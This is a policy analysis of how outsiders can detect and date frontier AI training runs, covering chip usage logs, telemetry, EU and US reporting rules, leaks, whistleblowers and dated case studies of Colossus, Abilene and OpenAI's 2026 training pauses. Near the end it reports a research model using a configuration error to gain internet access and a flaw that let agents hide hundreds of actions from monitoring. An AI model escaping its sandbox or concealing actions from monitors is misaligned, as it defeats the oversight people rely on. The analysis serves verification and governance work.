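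The log behind these disclosures records the owner, code and time window of every research job, so it would reveal a single run, whereas the public report would give only the share of compute used for capabilities. Suppose a developer with 400,000 identical chips starts pretraining on 100,000 of them. If those chips had been serving customers, the capabilities share rises by 25 percentage points, or by 12.5 points in the first report if the run begins midway through the two-week reporting period. If the chips had been running capabilities experiments, the share does not change.

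Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, but only projects outside capabilities research, so a main pretraining run would never be among them. The public might not get a report at all, since Lifland considers publication desirable but less important than the audit. An auditor with access to the log could therefore know about a run within days, while a rival would have to wait for someone to pass the information on.

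### Runs on chips already installed

Usage records matter most when a developer starts a run on chips that are already installed. No new permit, chip delivery or building precedes such a run, so the evidence of capacity may be months or years old. This would happen if OpenAI pretrained Astra's successor on the same GPUs in Texas.

The job log could show, day by day, small experiments giving way to tests on more and more of the cluster, and then to one job that occupies most of it. An internal plan might reveal the run even earlier, since a developer with its own chips still has to decide which team gets them and when. The developer can change that plan without renegotiating a contract, so the planned start date is probably less reliable than one in a cloud reservation.

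When a developer owns its chips, as Meta and xAI do in their large clusters, there is no separate provider that an outsider could ask for records. A domestic regulator could demand the developer's own logs, as it could with meter readings, but a foreign government could not.

When a developer rents its GPUs, another company holds some of the evidence, and that company is sometimes a rival. xAI, for example, probably has billing and monitoring data on how Google uses the GPUs it rents at Colossus 2. Provider policies normally stop staff from looking at a customer's code and data without permission. They let providers collect technical data for billing and maintenance, though contracts may restrict who can see it and for what purpose. If xAI's engineers saw most of the rented GPUs start working in step, they could suspect a training run on the first day, long before the public knew.

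### What would make the records trustworthy

Whether these records can be trusted depends largely on who controls the hardware. A cloud customer can disguise its work, but Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for it to alter the provider's billing data. A developer that owns the chips also controls the software that reports on them.

Falsified records are a serious problem with current hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity. Someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. If a developer owns its chips and wants to cheat, its allocation of computing therefore cannot yet be reliably verified, although the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes this among the things that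 it may be possible to verify now or soon.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their accuracy figures hold only if the readings are genuine. To guarantee that, they say, the owner must be unable to tamper with how the chip's counters are read, and the chip must sign each reading so that nobody can replace it with an old recording of permitted work. The monitoring software also needs protection, because an owner could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

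Inspectors could attach their own probes to the chips' power supply, as Gargiulo and Kulp did, instead of relying on the owner's counters, but they would probably need a permanent presence at the site. Monfared and colleagues propose sending each chip a calculation and timing the answer, since a busy chip responds more slowly. A slow answer indicates that the chip is in use but is weak evidence of what it is doing.

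A more direct test would check whether the model's weights in the chip's memory are changing, which happens in training but not in ordinary inference. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated this test moderately feasible and estimated it would take less than three years to develop. Existing classifiers also need testing on other hardware. Rahman and Tajdari used only Nvidia chips, so their results may not apply to a run on Google's or Huawei's chips.

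Even perfect records from declared chips would not rule out a training run on undeclared chips. A developer could report honestly on its known data centers while training a model on chips rented through another company. Auditors would therefore need an inventory of all the chips the developer uses, including rented ones. Outsiders are far from having one, given the gaps in Epoch AI's database.

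## Legal notices, company statements, leaks and model releases

Usage logs can show that a large job is running, but outsiders usually learn from a document or a person which model the job is for. A few laws require developers to report such facts to a regulator. Executives sometimes announce them, employees sometimes leak them, and a model's release reveals some of them.

### The EU's notification rule

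The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report a training run. It sets extra obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. This deadline was still in the official text in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 52*).

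The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate the compute for a large pretraining run before it starts, since they already allocate chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

The deadline therefore depends on when the developer makes the estimate, not on when training starts. A developer that makes its estimate on 1 February 2027 and starts training on 1 May has to give notice by 15 February, 75 days before the start. If it waits until 30 April to make the estimate, the notice is due on 14 May, 13 days after the start.

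The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not legally binding, so a developer might argue that it didn't know it would cross the threshold until it did. That would gain it little time. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the worked example passes 10²⁵ operations in less than three days, so the notice would be due by about day 17 of a 90-day run. The Commission is reviewing the threshold. If it rose to 10²⁶, the same cluster would cross it on day 29 and the notice would be due on day 43.

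The notice has to give the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. It doesn't have to give dates. A regulator who also knew the size of the cluster could estimate how long the run lasted, but only roughly without knowing the utilization.

Under the guidelines, a model still counts as the same model after its developer modifies it. One notice could therefore cover a series of products built on one pretraining run, so counting notices would track new pretraining runs better than counting product launches. But a developer would not need to file a new notice for a large reinforcement learning run on a model it has already reported.

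The rule also covers only models meant for the EU market. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include models that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a service it sells or affects the rights of people in the EU. A government laboratory outside Europe that keeps its model to itself would still not have to report it.

Rivals do not receive the notice that a developer sends to the Commission. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it may protect trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model to the list and does not require the list to include training dates. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify it, but it would first have to learn about the model in some other way.

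The power to fine took effect only on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal questions to developers later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and training data, and the Commission did not name the recipients.

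### Other duties to report

The AI Office can also ask for the length of a run. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a field for training time in calendar days and another for chip-days. Dividing chip-days by calendar days gives the average number of chips. The developer may round the calendar days to one significant figure, so runs of 100 and 145 days could both appear as 1 × 10². The form has no field for the start or end date, and the AI Office must keep the answers confidential.

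A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have given earlier notice. Every quarter, companies would have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations that they planned to carry out in the next six months. They would have reported a run planned well in advance three to six months before it started, minus the time needed to file. The proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

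California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. The report includes the release date but not the training dates. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert state officials to an unreleased model, but they are exempt from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, not training runs.

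China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. Its internet regulator publishes the names of registered services, so the public listing also comes after training.

| Report | When it is due | What it shows about timing | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice based on an estimate | Two weeks after the estimate | A run is planned or has just begun; duration only by calculation | European Commission |
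| EU notice on crossing the threshold | Two weeks after crossing | Start within about 17 days in the worked example; duration only by calculation | European Commission |
| US proposal of 2024 (abandoned) | Every quarter | A start is planned within six months | Commerce Department |
| EU documentation form | On request | Duration, possibly rounded | AI Office |
| EU training-data summary | At release | Sometimes an earliest possible end of training | Everyone |
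| California report | At release or earlier | Release date only | Everyone |

The reports that come early enough to be useful are therefore confidential, and the public ones come when the model is released. The voluntary disclosures that the AI Futures Project proposed would leave a similar gap between what the auditor knows and what the public knows.

### What companies and the press said about runs

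Companies sometimes reveal that a run has started, but often too vaguely to identify the model. On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". It released GPT-4.5 nine months later and GPT-5 more than fourteen months later. The statement might have referred to either model, or to a run that never became a product.

On 30 October 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told investors on a call that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s. Meta released the first of these models 157 days later, so a competitor who listened to the call had about five months' notice.

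Statements about a planned start are less reliable. In mid-September 2025 Elon Musk said xAI would begin training Grok 5 in a few weeks, and on 6 January 2026 the company said training was under way. If both statements were accurate, the start fell within a window of about three and a half months. Musk had first promised the model by the end of 2025 and then moved the date to early 2026.

Claims about how a run is going, or that it has ended, have varied in accuracy:

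| Date | Source | Claim | What followed | Days to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2025 | Elon Musk | xAI has finished pretraining Grok 3 | Release on 17 February 2025 | About 45 |
| 29 January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta has finished pretraining "Llama 4 mini" | First Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, none with that name | 66 |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth is still training | Meta never released it | – |
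| 14 August 2025 | Financial Times | DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips has failed | No confirmation from DeepSeek | – |
| 24 March 2026 | The Information | OpenAI has finished the initial training of "Spud" | Release as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 | 30 |
| 26 March 2026 | Fortune, from a draft that Anthropic had left publicly accessible | Anthropic has finished training Claude Mythos | Release to selected organizations on 7 April 2026 | 12 |

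Four of the claims were followed by a model release, 12 to 66 days later. An observer who needs 60 days to react would have had enough warning only for Llama 4, with 6 days to spare. None of the four could have helped anyone intervene before the end of pretraining. They also give only the latest date on which the work could have ended, since a company may wait weeks before mentioning it.

A leak can be accurate about a training run even if it gets the release date wrong. On 24 October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI had finished training a model called Orion in September and planned to release it by December. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the report as fake news. He later confirmed that Orion was the internal name for GPT-4.5, which came out on 27 February 2025. The December date was wrong, but the September date may well have been right. If so, the model came out five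 to six months after training finished.

Meta said in April 2025 that Llama 4 Behemoth was still training, which was probably accurate. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because it performed poorly. A competitor that treated the April statement as notice of a release would have prepared for one that didn't happen.

### Motives and missing cases

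Executives have reasons to present a run as early, large or successful, because such news helps them raise money, recruit researchers and keep customers. xAI, for example, said that Grok 5 was in training when it announced that it had raised $20 billion. Statements to investors by a listed company such as Meta deserve somewhat more trust, because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, but a phrase like "in training" could still refer to test jobs.

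Developers also have good reasons to say nothing. Announcing a start date invites questions if the model is late, helps competitors predict when it will arrive, and may attract regulators. A Chinese developer might not want to reveal which chips it has. Silence is therefore weak evidence that no run is taking place. OpenAI, for example, kept quiet about GPT-4 for months after pretraining it.

The examples above don't show how often leaks are right, because people remember the ones that came true. Suppose the press reports 40 times in a year that a company has finished a large run, and a matching model appears within two months in 10 of those cases. Someone who starts from the 10 releases and looks for earlier reports will find 10 accurate leaks and no errors, although the success rate was 25%. The same search would also miss any run that produced neither a leak nor a release.

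A better test would record every claim on the day it appears, with the model, event and date claimed, and check them all a year later. Some would remain unresolved, like the report about DeepSeek. Counting those as false or leaving them out would be equally misleading.

### What insiders know

An instrument may detect that 100,000 chips have started working in step, but an employee can say whether the job is the main run for the next flagship model or a large experiment. Employees can also know about the decision to train long before any chip starts work. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said in an April 2025 video that the project had begun about two years earlier. Someone who reported the decision at the time could have given far more warning than a power meter, but the plan might still have changed.

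Insiders can also reveal sites and projects that leave no visible trace. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible sources. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively ready to use because they need no new technology, but think it is unclear how well the programs would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

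If each person who knows about a secret run has a 0.1% chance per month of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it during a three-month run is 45% with 200 such people and 6% with 20. The 0.1% is invented, and colleagues influence each other, so the real numbers could be very different. But the example illustrates why *Verification methods* lists secrecy and small organizations as ways to defeat whistleblowing.

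Governments can try to make whistleblowing more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar program for secret AI projects, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The EU already has a channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations to the AI Office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but it is confidential, so a rival would not see the reports.

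Rewards make insiders more likely to report, but do not determine when they do. An employee may hesitate for months, wait until leaving the company or first try to resolve the matter internally. The recipient then has to check the story without exposing the source. A state can also prevent its employees from contacting anyone abroad. An observer therefore cannot rely on hearing from an insider before a particular run begins, or even before it ends.

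Questioning employees regularly would make the timing of disclosures more predictable. *Verification methods* proposes interviewing them in person, which would help if their employer or government blocked other channels. Scher suggests that several employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way or planned. If they signed honestly on 1 January but refused on 1 April, the decision to pursue such research would fall between those dates. This works only if an agreement gives inspectors access to the staff and the people who sign would know about a secret project.

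### Dating a run from the released model

Developers often give the date of a released model's most recent training data. Meta gave August 2024 as the cutoff for the Llama 4 models' pretraining data. Zuckerberg's statement shows that pretraining began no later than 30 October. If Meta settled on the data before it started, pretraining began no earlier than 1 August, which puts the start in a window of about three months. But the cutoff may be much earlier than the start, and a developer can add newer data during a run.

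The EU's training-data summaries should provide such dates for many models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the period in which the developer collected web data, with some leeway if that is impractical to establish. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, so a late date, such as the one for Astra, doesn't show that pretraining was still going on.

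Many summaries are missing or too vague for this. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that Anthropic used wording like "some data was collected up to" a given date, and that Google had published one document for a whole family of models. The researchers could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, so an American observer would learn nothing about DeepSeek or Alibaba from this source.

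If the developer hasn't published a training cutoff date, an observer can question the model about recent events and look for the month after which its answers get worse. This gives a rough estimate at best. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data contains relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff, and the estimate may be too early. Post-training on newer material can push the estimate later.

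Technical reports sometimes give enough information to calculate how long training took. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model took 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, or about 54 days. It released the model on 26 December 2024, so pretraining began no later than 2 November. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 Scout gives 5 million GPU-hours but not the number of GPUs. Training would have taken about 21 days on 10,000 GPUs or two days on 100,000.

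All of this evidence arrives after the run. If a developer releases a model 30 days after a 90-day pretraining run ends, the release has a lead time of −120 days relative to the start of the run and −30 days relative to the end. For GPT-4, the lead time relative to the end was around −210 days. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders have no release to work from.

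## Three dated cases: Colossus, Abilene and OpenAI's August 2026 pause

Two American data centers have left enough dated records to compare different kinds of evidence about the same events. xAI set up its first Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, within a few months in 2024 and used it to train Grok 3. OpenAI's partners took over a year to open the first building at Abilene, Texas. The third case, a two-week pause in training that OpenAI announced in August 2026, tests how well outsiders can detect a much shorter event.

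### Colossus and Grok 3

Elon Musk gave two start dates for Colossus. On 22 July 2024 he posted on X that training had begun at about 4:20 that morning on 100,000 H100s. On 2 September he wrote that xAI had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online over the weekend. The table gives lead times to both dates, using 1 September for the second.

| Date | Signal | Basis | Days before 22 July | Days before 1 September |
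|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2024 | The Information reports that Musk has told investors about a planned supercomputer | Company plan, through the press | 58 | 99 |
| 5 June 2024 | The Greater Memphis Chamber announces the site | Company and local officials | 47 | 88 |
| 9 July 2024 | A utility map shows an 8-megawatt substation and a future one of 150 megawatts | Utility | 13 | 54 |
| 22 July 2024 | Musk says training has started | Company only | 0 | 41 |
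| Late August 2024 | The Southern Environmental Law Center reports at least 18 gas turbines | Outside observers | About −35 | About 6 |
| 2 September 2024 | Musk says the full cluster is online | Company only | −42 | −1 |
| 7 November 2024 | The Tennessee Valley Authority approves 150 megawatts | Public decision | −108 | −67 |
| Early January 2025 | Musk says Grok 3 has finished pretraining | Company only | About −165 | About −125 |
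| 17 February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 | Public event | −210 | −169 |
| 31 March 2025 | A chartered flight photographs 35 turbines | Aerial images | −252 | −211 |
| May 2025 | The utility says xAI is receiving 150 megawatts | Utility | About −300 | About −255 |

The earliest signal, The Information's report, was also the most misleading. It gave autumn 2025 as the target for the supercomputer, about a year later than Musk's eventual dates, and did not name Memphis. A rival that relied on it would have expected more than a year to prepare.

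Images of construction could not have given much earlier warning, because xAI used a former Electrolux factory and did not have to clear land or build a new roof. Musk said in September that the whole project had taken 122 days, which puts its start at around 2 May, only 23 days before the first press report.

Memphis Light, Gas and Water's map, which the utility drew on an old satellite image and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, helps check the July claim. At about a kilowatt per H100, the existing 8-megawatt substation could have run about 8,000 of the 100,000 chips. If all the chips were running on 22 July, turbines must have powered the rest. The late-August turbine count doesn't show how many turbines were working a month earlier.

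Musk's two statements are compatible if part of the cluster started running in July and the rest by September. He didn't name the model being trained in either one, but it was probably Grok 3, since he had said on 1 July that Grok 3 would train on 100,000 H100s. The July job could still have been a test. Grok 3's pretraining lasted about 165 days if it began on 22 July, or about 125 if it began on 1 September.

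Official records of the site's power came too late to warn of Grok 3's training run. In May 2025, three months after Grok 3's release, the utility reported that xAI was drawing 8 megawatts through the old substation and 142 through the new one. The notice doesn't show when the larger supply began. Local regulators approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first training start date Musk claimed. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in an image from that October.

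### Abilene, from cleared land to GPT-5.5

Outsiders had much more notice of the Abilene campus because its builders started with empty land. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates the start of vertical construction on the first two buildings to September 2024. OpenAI first claimed to be computing there on 22 July 2025, when it said it had recently begun early training and inference work. Edwards (2025) covered the announcement the next day in *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas*.

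| Date | Signal | Basis | Days before 22 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | Epoch AI's timeline | 417 |
| September 2024 | Vertical construction begins | Cleanview | 295–324 |
| 28 June 2025 | Building 1 looks nearly finished, with chillers in place | Epoch AI's timeline | 24 |
| 22 July 2025 | OpenAI says early work is running on the first racks, which arrived in June | Company only | 0 |
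| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks complete | Satellite image | −66 |
| 30 September 2025 | The builder, Crusoe, says the first phase is live | Company only | −70 |
| 24 December 2025 | Planned completion of work on Building 2 | State filing | −155 |
| 24 March 2026 | The Information reports that OpenAI has finished initial training of "Spud" | Press | −245 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases Spud as GPT-5.5 | Public event | −275 |

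Only someone already looking at that piece of land could have had the 417 days' notice. Epoch AI launched its public database on 4 November 2025, 522 days after the clearing began and more than three months after OpenAI said it was using the site.

Epoch AI also notes that interior work on Building 1 was not due to finish until September 2025. Anyone who relied on that schedule would have estimated the start of computing about two months too late. The first racks can run before workers finish the rest of a building, so smaller jobs may start before the completion date.

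Later estimates of the site's capacity changed quickly. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operational. Five days later, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only two were. Epoch AI moved the date for Buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May, according to its *Changelog*. Both had looked complete in a March image, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two.

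OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* finally linked a named model to the site, saying that the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene on Nvidia's GB200 systems. The first GB200 racks arrived there in June 2025. If pretraining took at least 90 days and ended by the time of The Information's report, it began between June and 24 December 2025. If it also needed all of Building 1, it began no earlier than about 26 September, which narrows the possible start dates to an 89-day window.

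Coverage of the end of that run shows how a vague date can become a precise one. Autokaam's *2M-Token GPT-6 Torches Anthropic's Lead* (2026) gives 24 March as the day pretraining finished, but that is the date of The Information's report, which said only that the initial training was over. Autokaam also called the model GPT-6 and expected its release in May or June.

### Whether OpenAI trained Astra at Abilene

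OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, but in Axios's report the company says only that it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't name a training site.

The case for Abilene rests mainly on the lack of an alternative. Stargate has two other Texas sites, in Shackelford and Milam counties. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* found no computing power online at the Shackelford site on 8 July 2026, less than a month before OpenAI announced results from a working version of Astra. Epoch AI found no operating capacity at the Milam site in April and cited filings that scheduled its first building for October.

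Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave a figure of about 100,000 for Astra. The text of PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* describes this as a number of server racks, which cannot be right because 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and need more than 10 gigawatts. Huang also mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs. That matches the full Abilene campus of eight buildings with 50,000 GPUs each, but it doesn't prove anything about the run.

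If Abilene is the right site, its capacity helps narrow the start date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Two buildings hold about 100,000, so a larger run would have needed a third. Oracle's post implies that the third building was not yet operating on 22 April, and Epoch AI estimates that it was operating by 23 May.

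If OpenAI waited for the third building before starting the run, it had at most 101 days before it announced Astra's mathematical results on 1 August, or 70 days using Epoch AI's date. Infobae reported a run of 90 to 120 days. Only the short end of that range fits in 101 days, and none of it fits in 70. OpenAI may instead have started training in the first two buildings and added chips later.

If GPT-5.5 occupied most of the first two buildings until about 24 March, Astra's pretraining could hardly have begun there before then. A 90-day run that ended by 1 August had to start by 3 May. These assumptions give a 40-day window for the start, from 24 March to 3 May.

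The window would be wrong if GPT-5.5 had finished weeks before the press reported it, or had used only one building. *GPT-6*, a page by the model tracker LifeArchitect, estimates that training started around January 2026. If that training took place at Abilene, the two models probably shared the site for over two months, which is possible but would have left less of the site for each.

### What OpenAI stopped in August

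The August pause consisted of several separate stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and the company's later account of Astra's path to release give these details:

| Work that stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face | Gradually, after a review of each workload |
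| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the break-in, no exact date | Two weeks later, no exact date |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security standard | By 18 August | As OpenAI moved each workload to a safer environment |
| The largest planned RL run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No exact date | Still on hold on 1 September |

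OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it lasted 14 days and had ended by then, it began by 4 August. It began sometime after the July break-in, so even a reader of OpenAI's own statements could date the start only to within a few weeks.

LifeArchitect gives much narrower dates, 14 to 28 August. These don't fit, because a pause that began on 14 August would have lasted only four days when OpenAI described it as a completed two-week pause. The dates seem to combine the length of the first pause with the end of the longer hold on the largest run.

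OpenAI's statements don't make clear whether that largest run had started before the pause. In August the company called it "planned" and said it remained on hold, which suggests it may not have started, but in September OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" the run. Stopping the run might have reduced power use if it was already using a large share of a cluster, but if it had not begun, there was no drop for a meter to detect.

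In its announcement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and didn't mention pretraining. It also said that the pause "did not halt all research". Intense activity at an OpenAI site in early August would therefore have given an observer no reason to conclude that the company was breaking its word.

### What could have confirmed the pause

Oracle was probably in the best position to confirm a stop at Abilene, because it owns the chips and may have had monitoring data on them. But OpenAI didn't name the site of the paused runs in either of its two accounts, so Abilene is only a possibility. A rival would also have needed someone at Oracle or OpenAI to pass the information on.

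The utility might have detected a large stop from electricity readings, but changes elsewhere on the campus could have hidden it. Epoch AI's figures imply that 100,000 GPUs at Abilene account for 206 megawatts of IT power. Buildings 5 and 6, which Oracle had delivered by 10 September, added another 206 megawatts. If some of their chips came into use while a run on 100,000 GPUs was paused, total demand might have barely fallen.

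OpenAI could also have given the idle chips other work. Its new monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, added to demand in the same weeks. The rhythm of power use might not have helped outside observers detect the pause either, since it is probably weaker in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

Satellite images were too infrequent to help. By 1 November Epoch AI had five high-resolution images of Abilene, the latest from 27 July, when the pause may not yet have begun. Even an image taken during the pause could not have shown what the chips were doing.

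In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it would delay the release. This is evidence that they discussed the release, but not that OpenAI interrupted training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) relies on OpenAI's statement for the pause.

The restart is easier to date than the pause only because OpenAI gave the day. On 1 September, it disclosed that the largest run had restarted on 28 August, an availability lag of four days. Confirming the date independently would have required usage records from the cluster or an insider who knew which job had begun. Astra's release on 3 September did not help date the restart, because the restarted run was for later versions of the model.

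### The September pause

In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company later said that reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Those dates put the start of the pause on 20 September.

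This pause seems to have been broader than the August one, since it also affected internal use of the models, so it might have caused a larger fall in activity. But OpenAI would still have had customers to serve, and accounts of the pause include no power readings or usage data.

The end of this pause had a much longer availability lag than the restart in August. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For 22 days, anyone relying on the company's announcements could have believed that its most advanced models were still on hold. A rival that slowed its own work in response would have done so needlessly for three weeks.

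Outside reviewers had some access to OpenAI in 2026, but they were not checking when training stopped or resumed, and their findings are not independent evidence of either. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in the company's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

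### The same cases without company statements

In all these cases, the most precise dates for training came from the developer. Musk gave his to the minute, and OpenAI gave the restart in August to the day. Removing such statements shows how much an observer could have worked out from other evidence:

| Event | Date according to the company | Date from other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Grok 3's pretraining | 22 July or about 1 September 2024 | 9 July to 19 November 2024 |
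| First AI work at Abilene | Shortly before 22 July 2025 | 28 June to 26 September 2025 |
| Restart of OpenAI's largest RL run | 28 August 2026 | None |
| September pause | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | None |

The range for Grok 3 assumes that the site had only its 8-megawatt substation on 9 July and that pretraining took at least 90 days before the release. It also depends on knowing that xAI trained the model at Colossus, which outsiders learned from the company. The range for Abilene assumes that no chips were running while Building 1 still looked unfinished. OpenAI's July statement falls inside this range, so it is consistent with the images, but the images alone leave a gap of 90 days.

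The two sites also show that construction gives more notice when a developer clears land than when it reuses a building. Land clearing at Abilene preceded OpenAI's first reported work there by 417 days. Colossus was set up in an existing factory, so there was no land clearing to see, and the site was announced 47 days before the claimed start of training. A developer that used an existing factory as xAI did, but didn't post about it as Musk did, would give outsiders neither the earliest physical signal nor the most precise statement.

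These cases all come from the United States, where Epoch AI covers the most sites. A Memphis utility published the location of its substations, an environmental group could hire a plane, and Oracle discussed Abilene with its investors. A foreign government that controls its utilities and airspace could withhold all of this evidence. Its data centers might still be visible from space, but these cases don't show how long it would take to find them or to notice that a run had begun. Because they are famous cases, they also can't show how often a run goes unnoticed.

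xAI and OpenAI also chose to publicise what they were doing. A state that had promised to stop training would have a reason to announce a pause whether or not it had stopped. On the public evidence from August 2026, a false announcement would have looked the same as a true one.

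## How long rivals need to react

How much warning a rival needs depends partly on how it intends to respond. A government can ask a question within days, but a large data center takes a year or more to build. A rival company can start its own training run, strengthen its safeguards or add capacity. A rival state can also demand an explanation, send inspectors, invoke an agreement, impose sanctions or threaten to disable the project. Nobody has timed most of these responses for AI, so the figures below combine precedents from other fields with assumptions.

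### From a question to a new data center

If the two sides already talk, it is reasonable to assume that getting an explanation from the rival takes a week. The United States and China have an AI dialogue, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that they use it to prepare ways of checking each other's AI work. But the rival's explanation may be false, and asking for one shows the rival what the observer has noticed.

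Strengthening safeguards can also be quick, and a company might do it if it expected a rival's model to be unusually good at finding software flaws. As a rough guide, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted 14 and 11 days, although some work stayed on hold for longer.

Starting a run on installed chips might take two weeks if the data and code are ready. A company with a cluster equal to its rival's would then need about 104 days in total to match the rival's 90 days of pretraining.

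An agreement can set the response time in advance. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions resumed 30 days later, as a 2015 Security Council resolution required. Inspections can take longer. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, inspectors would arrive in the country within six days of a request and normally have up to 60 days to work.

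New sanctions might take 90 days to draft and coordinate with allies, and they would do little to stop a training run that uses chips the rival already has. For coercion, 45 days would give a government time to check the evidence, make a threat and set a deadline. A cyberattack could be faster if the attacker already had access to the rival's systems. Building equal computing capacity usually takes longest. A year is fast for a gigawatt site, though xAI set up its smaller first cluster in 122 days.

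The table gives the warning margin, in days, for acting before a 90-day pretraining run ends. Each column heading gives the lead time. The filing appears a year before the site opens, the roof is finished 150 days before, and pretraining starts on opening day. The quarterly usage report arrives on day 75 of the run, and the release comes 30 days after pretraining ends.

| Response (days needed) | Power filing (455) | Finished roof (240) | Start seen on first day (90) | Quarterly report (15) | Release (−30) |
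|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation (7) | 448 | 233 | 83 | 8 | −37 |
| Add safeguards (14) | 441 | 226 | 76 | 1 | −44 |
| Invoke an agreement (30) | 425 | 210 | 60 | −15 | −60 |
| Coerce (45) | 410 | 195 | 45 | −30 | −75 |
| Inspect (60) | 395 | 180 | 30 | −45 | −90 |
| Impose new sanctions (90) | 365 | 150 | 0 | −75 | −120 |
| Finish a matching run (104) | 351 | 136 | −14 | −89 | −134 |
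| Build equal capacity (365) | 90 | −125 | −275 | −350 | −395 |

If an observer detects a 90-day training run on its first day, a 60-day inspection can finish 30 days before the run ends. A competitor that starts a matching run in response will finish 14 days after its rival. Detection on the first day is too late for a government that wants to prevent the run from starting, because the inspection would finish 60 days after the start.

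The large margins for filings and roofs depend on evidence of capacity. A company can reasonably build more data centers because a rival is doing so, and it can improve its own security without knowing what the rival's site is for. A state would find it much harder to justify sanctions or an attack over a building that might only serve customers.

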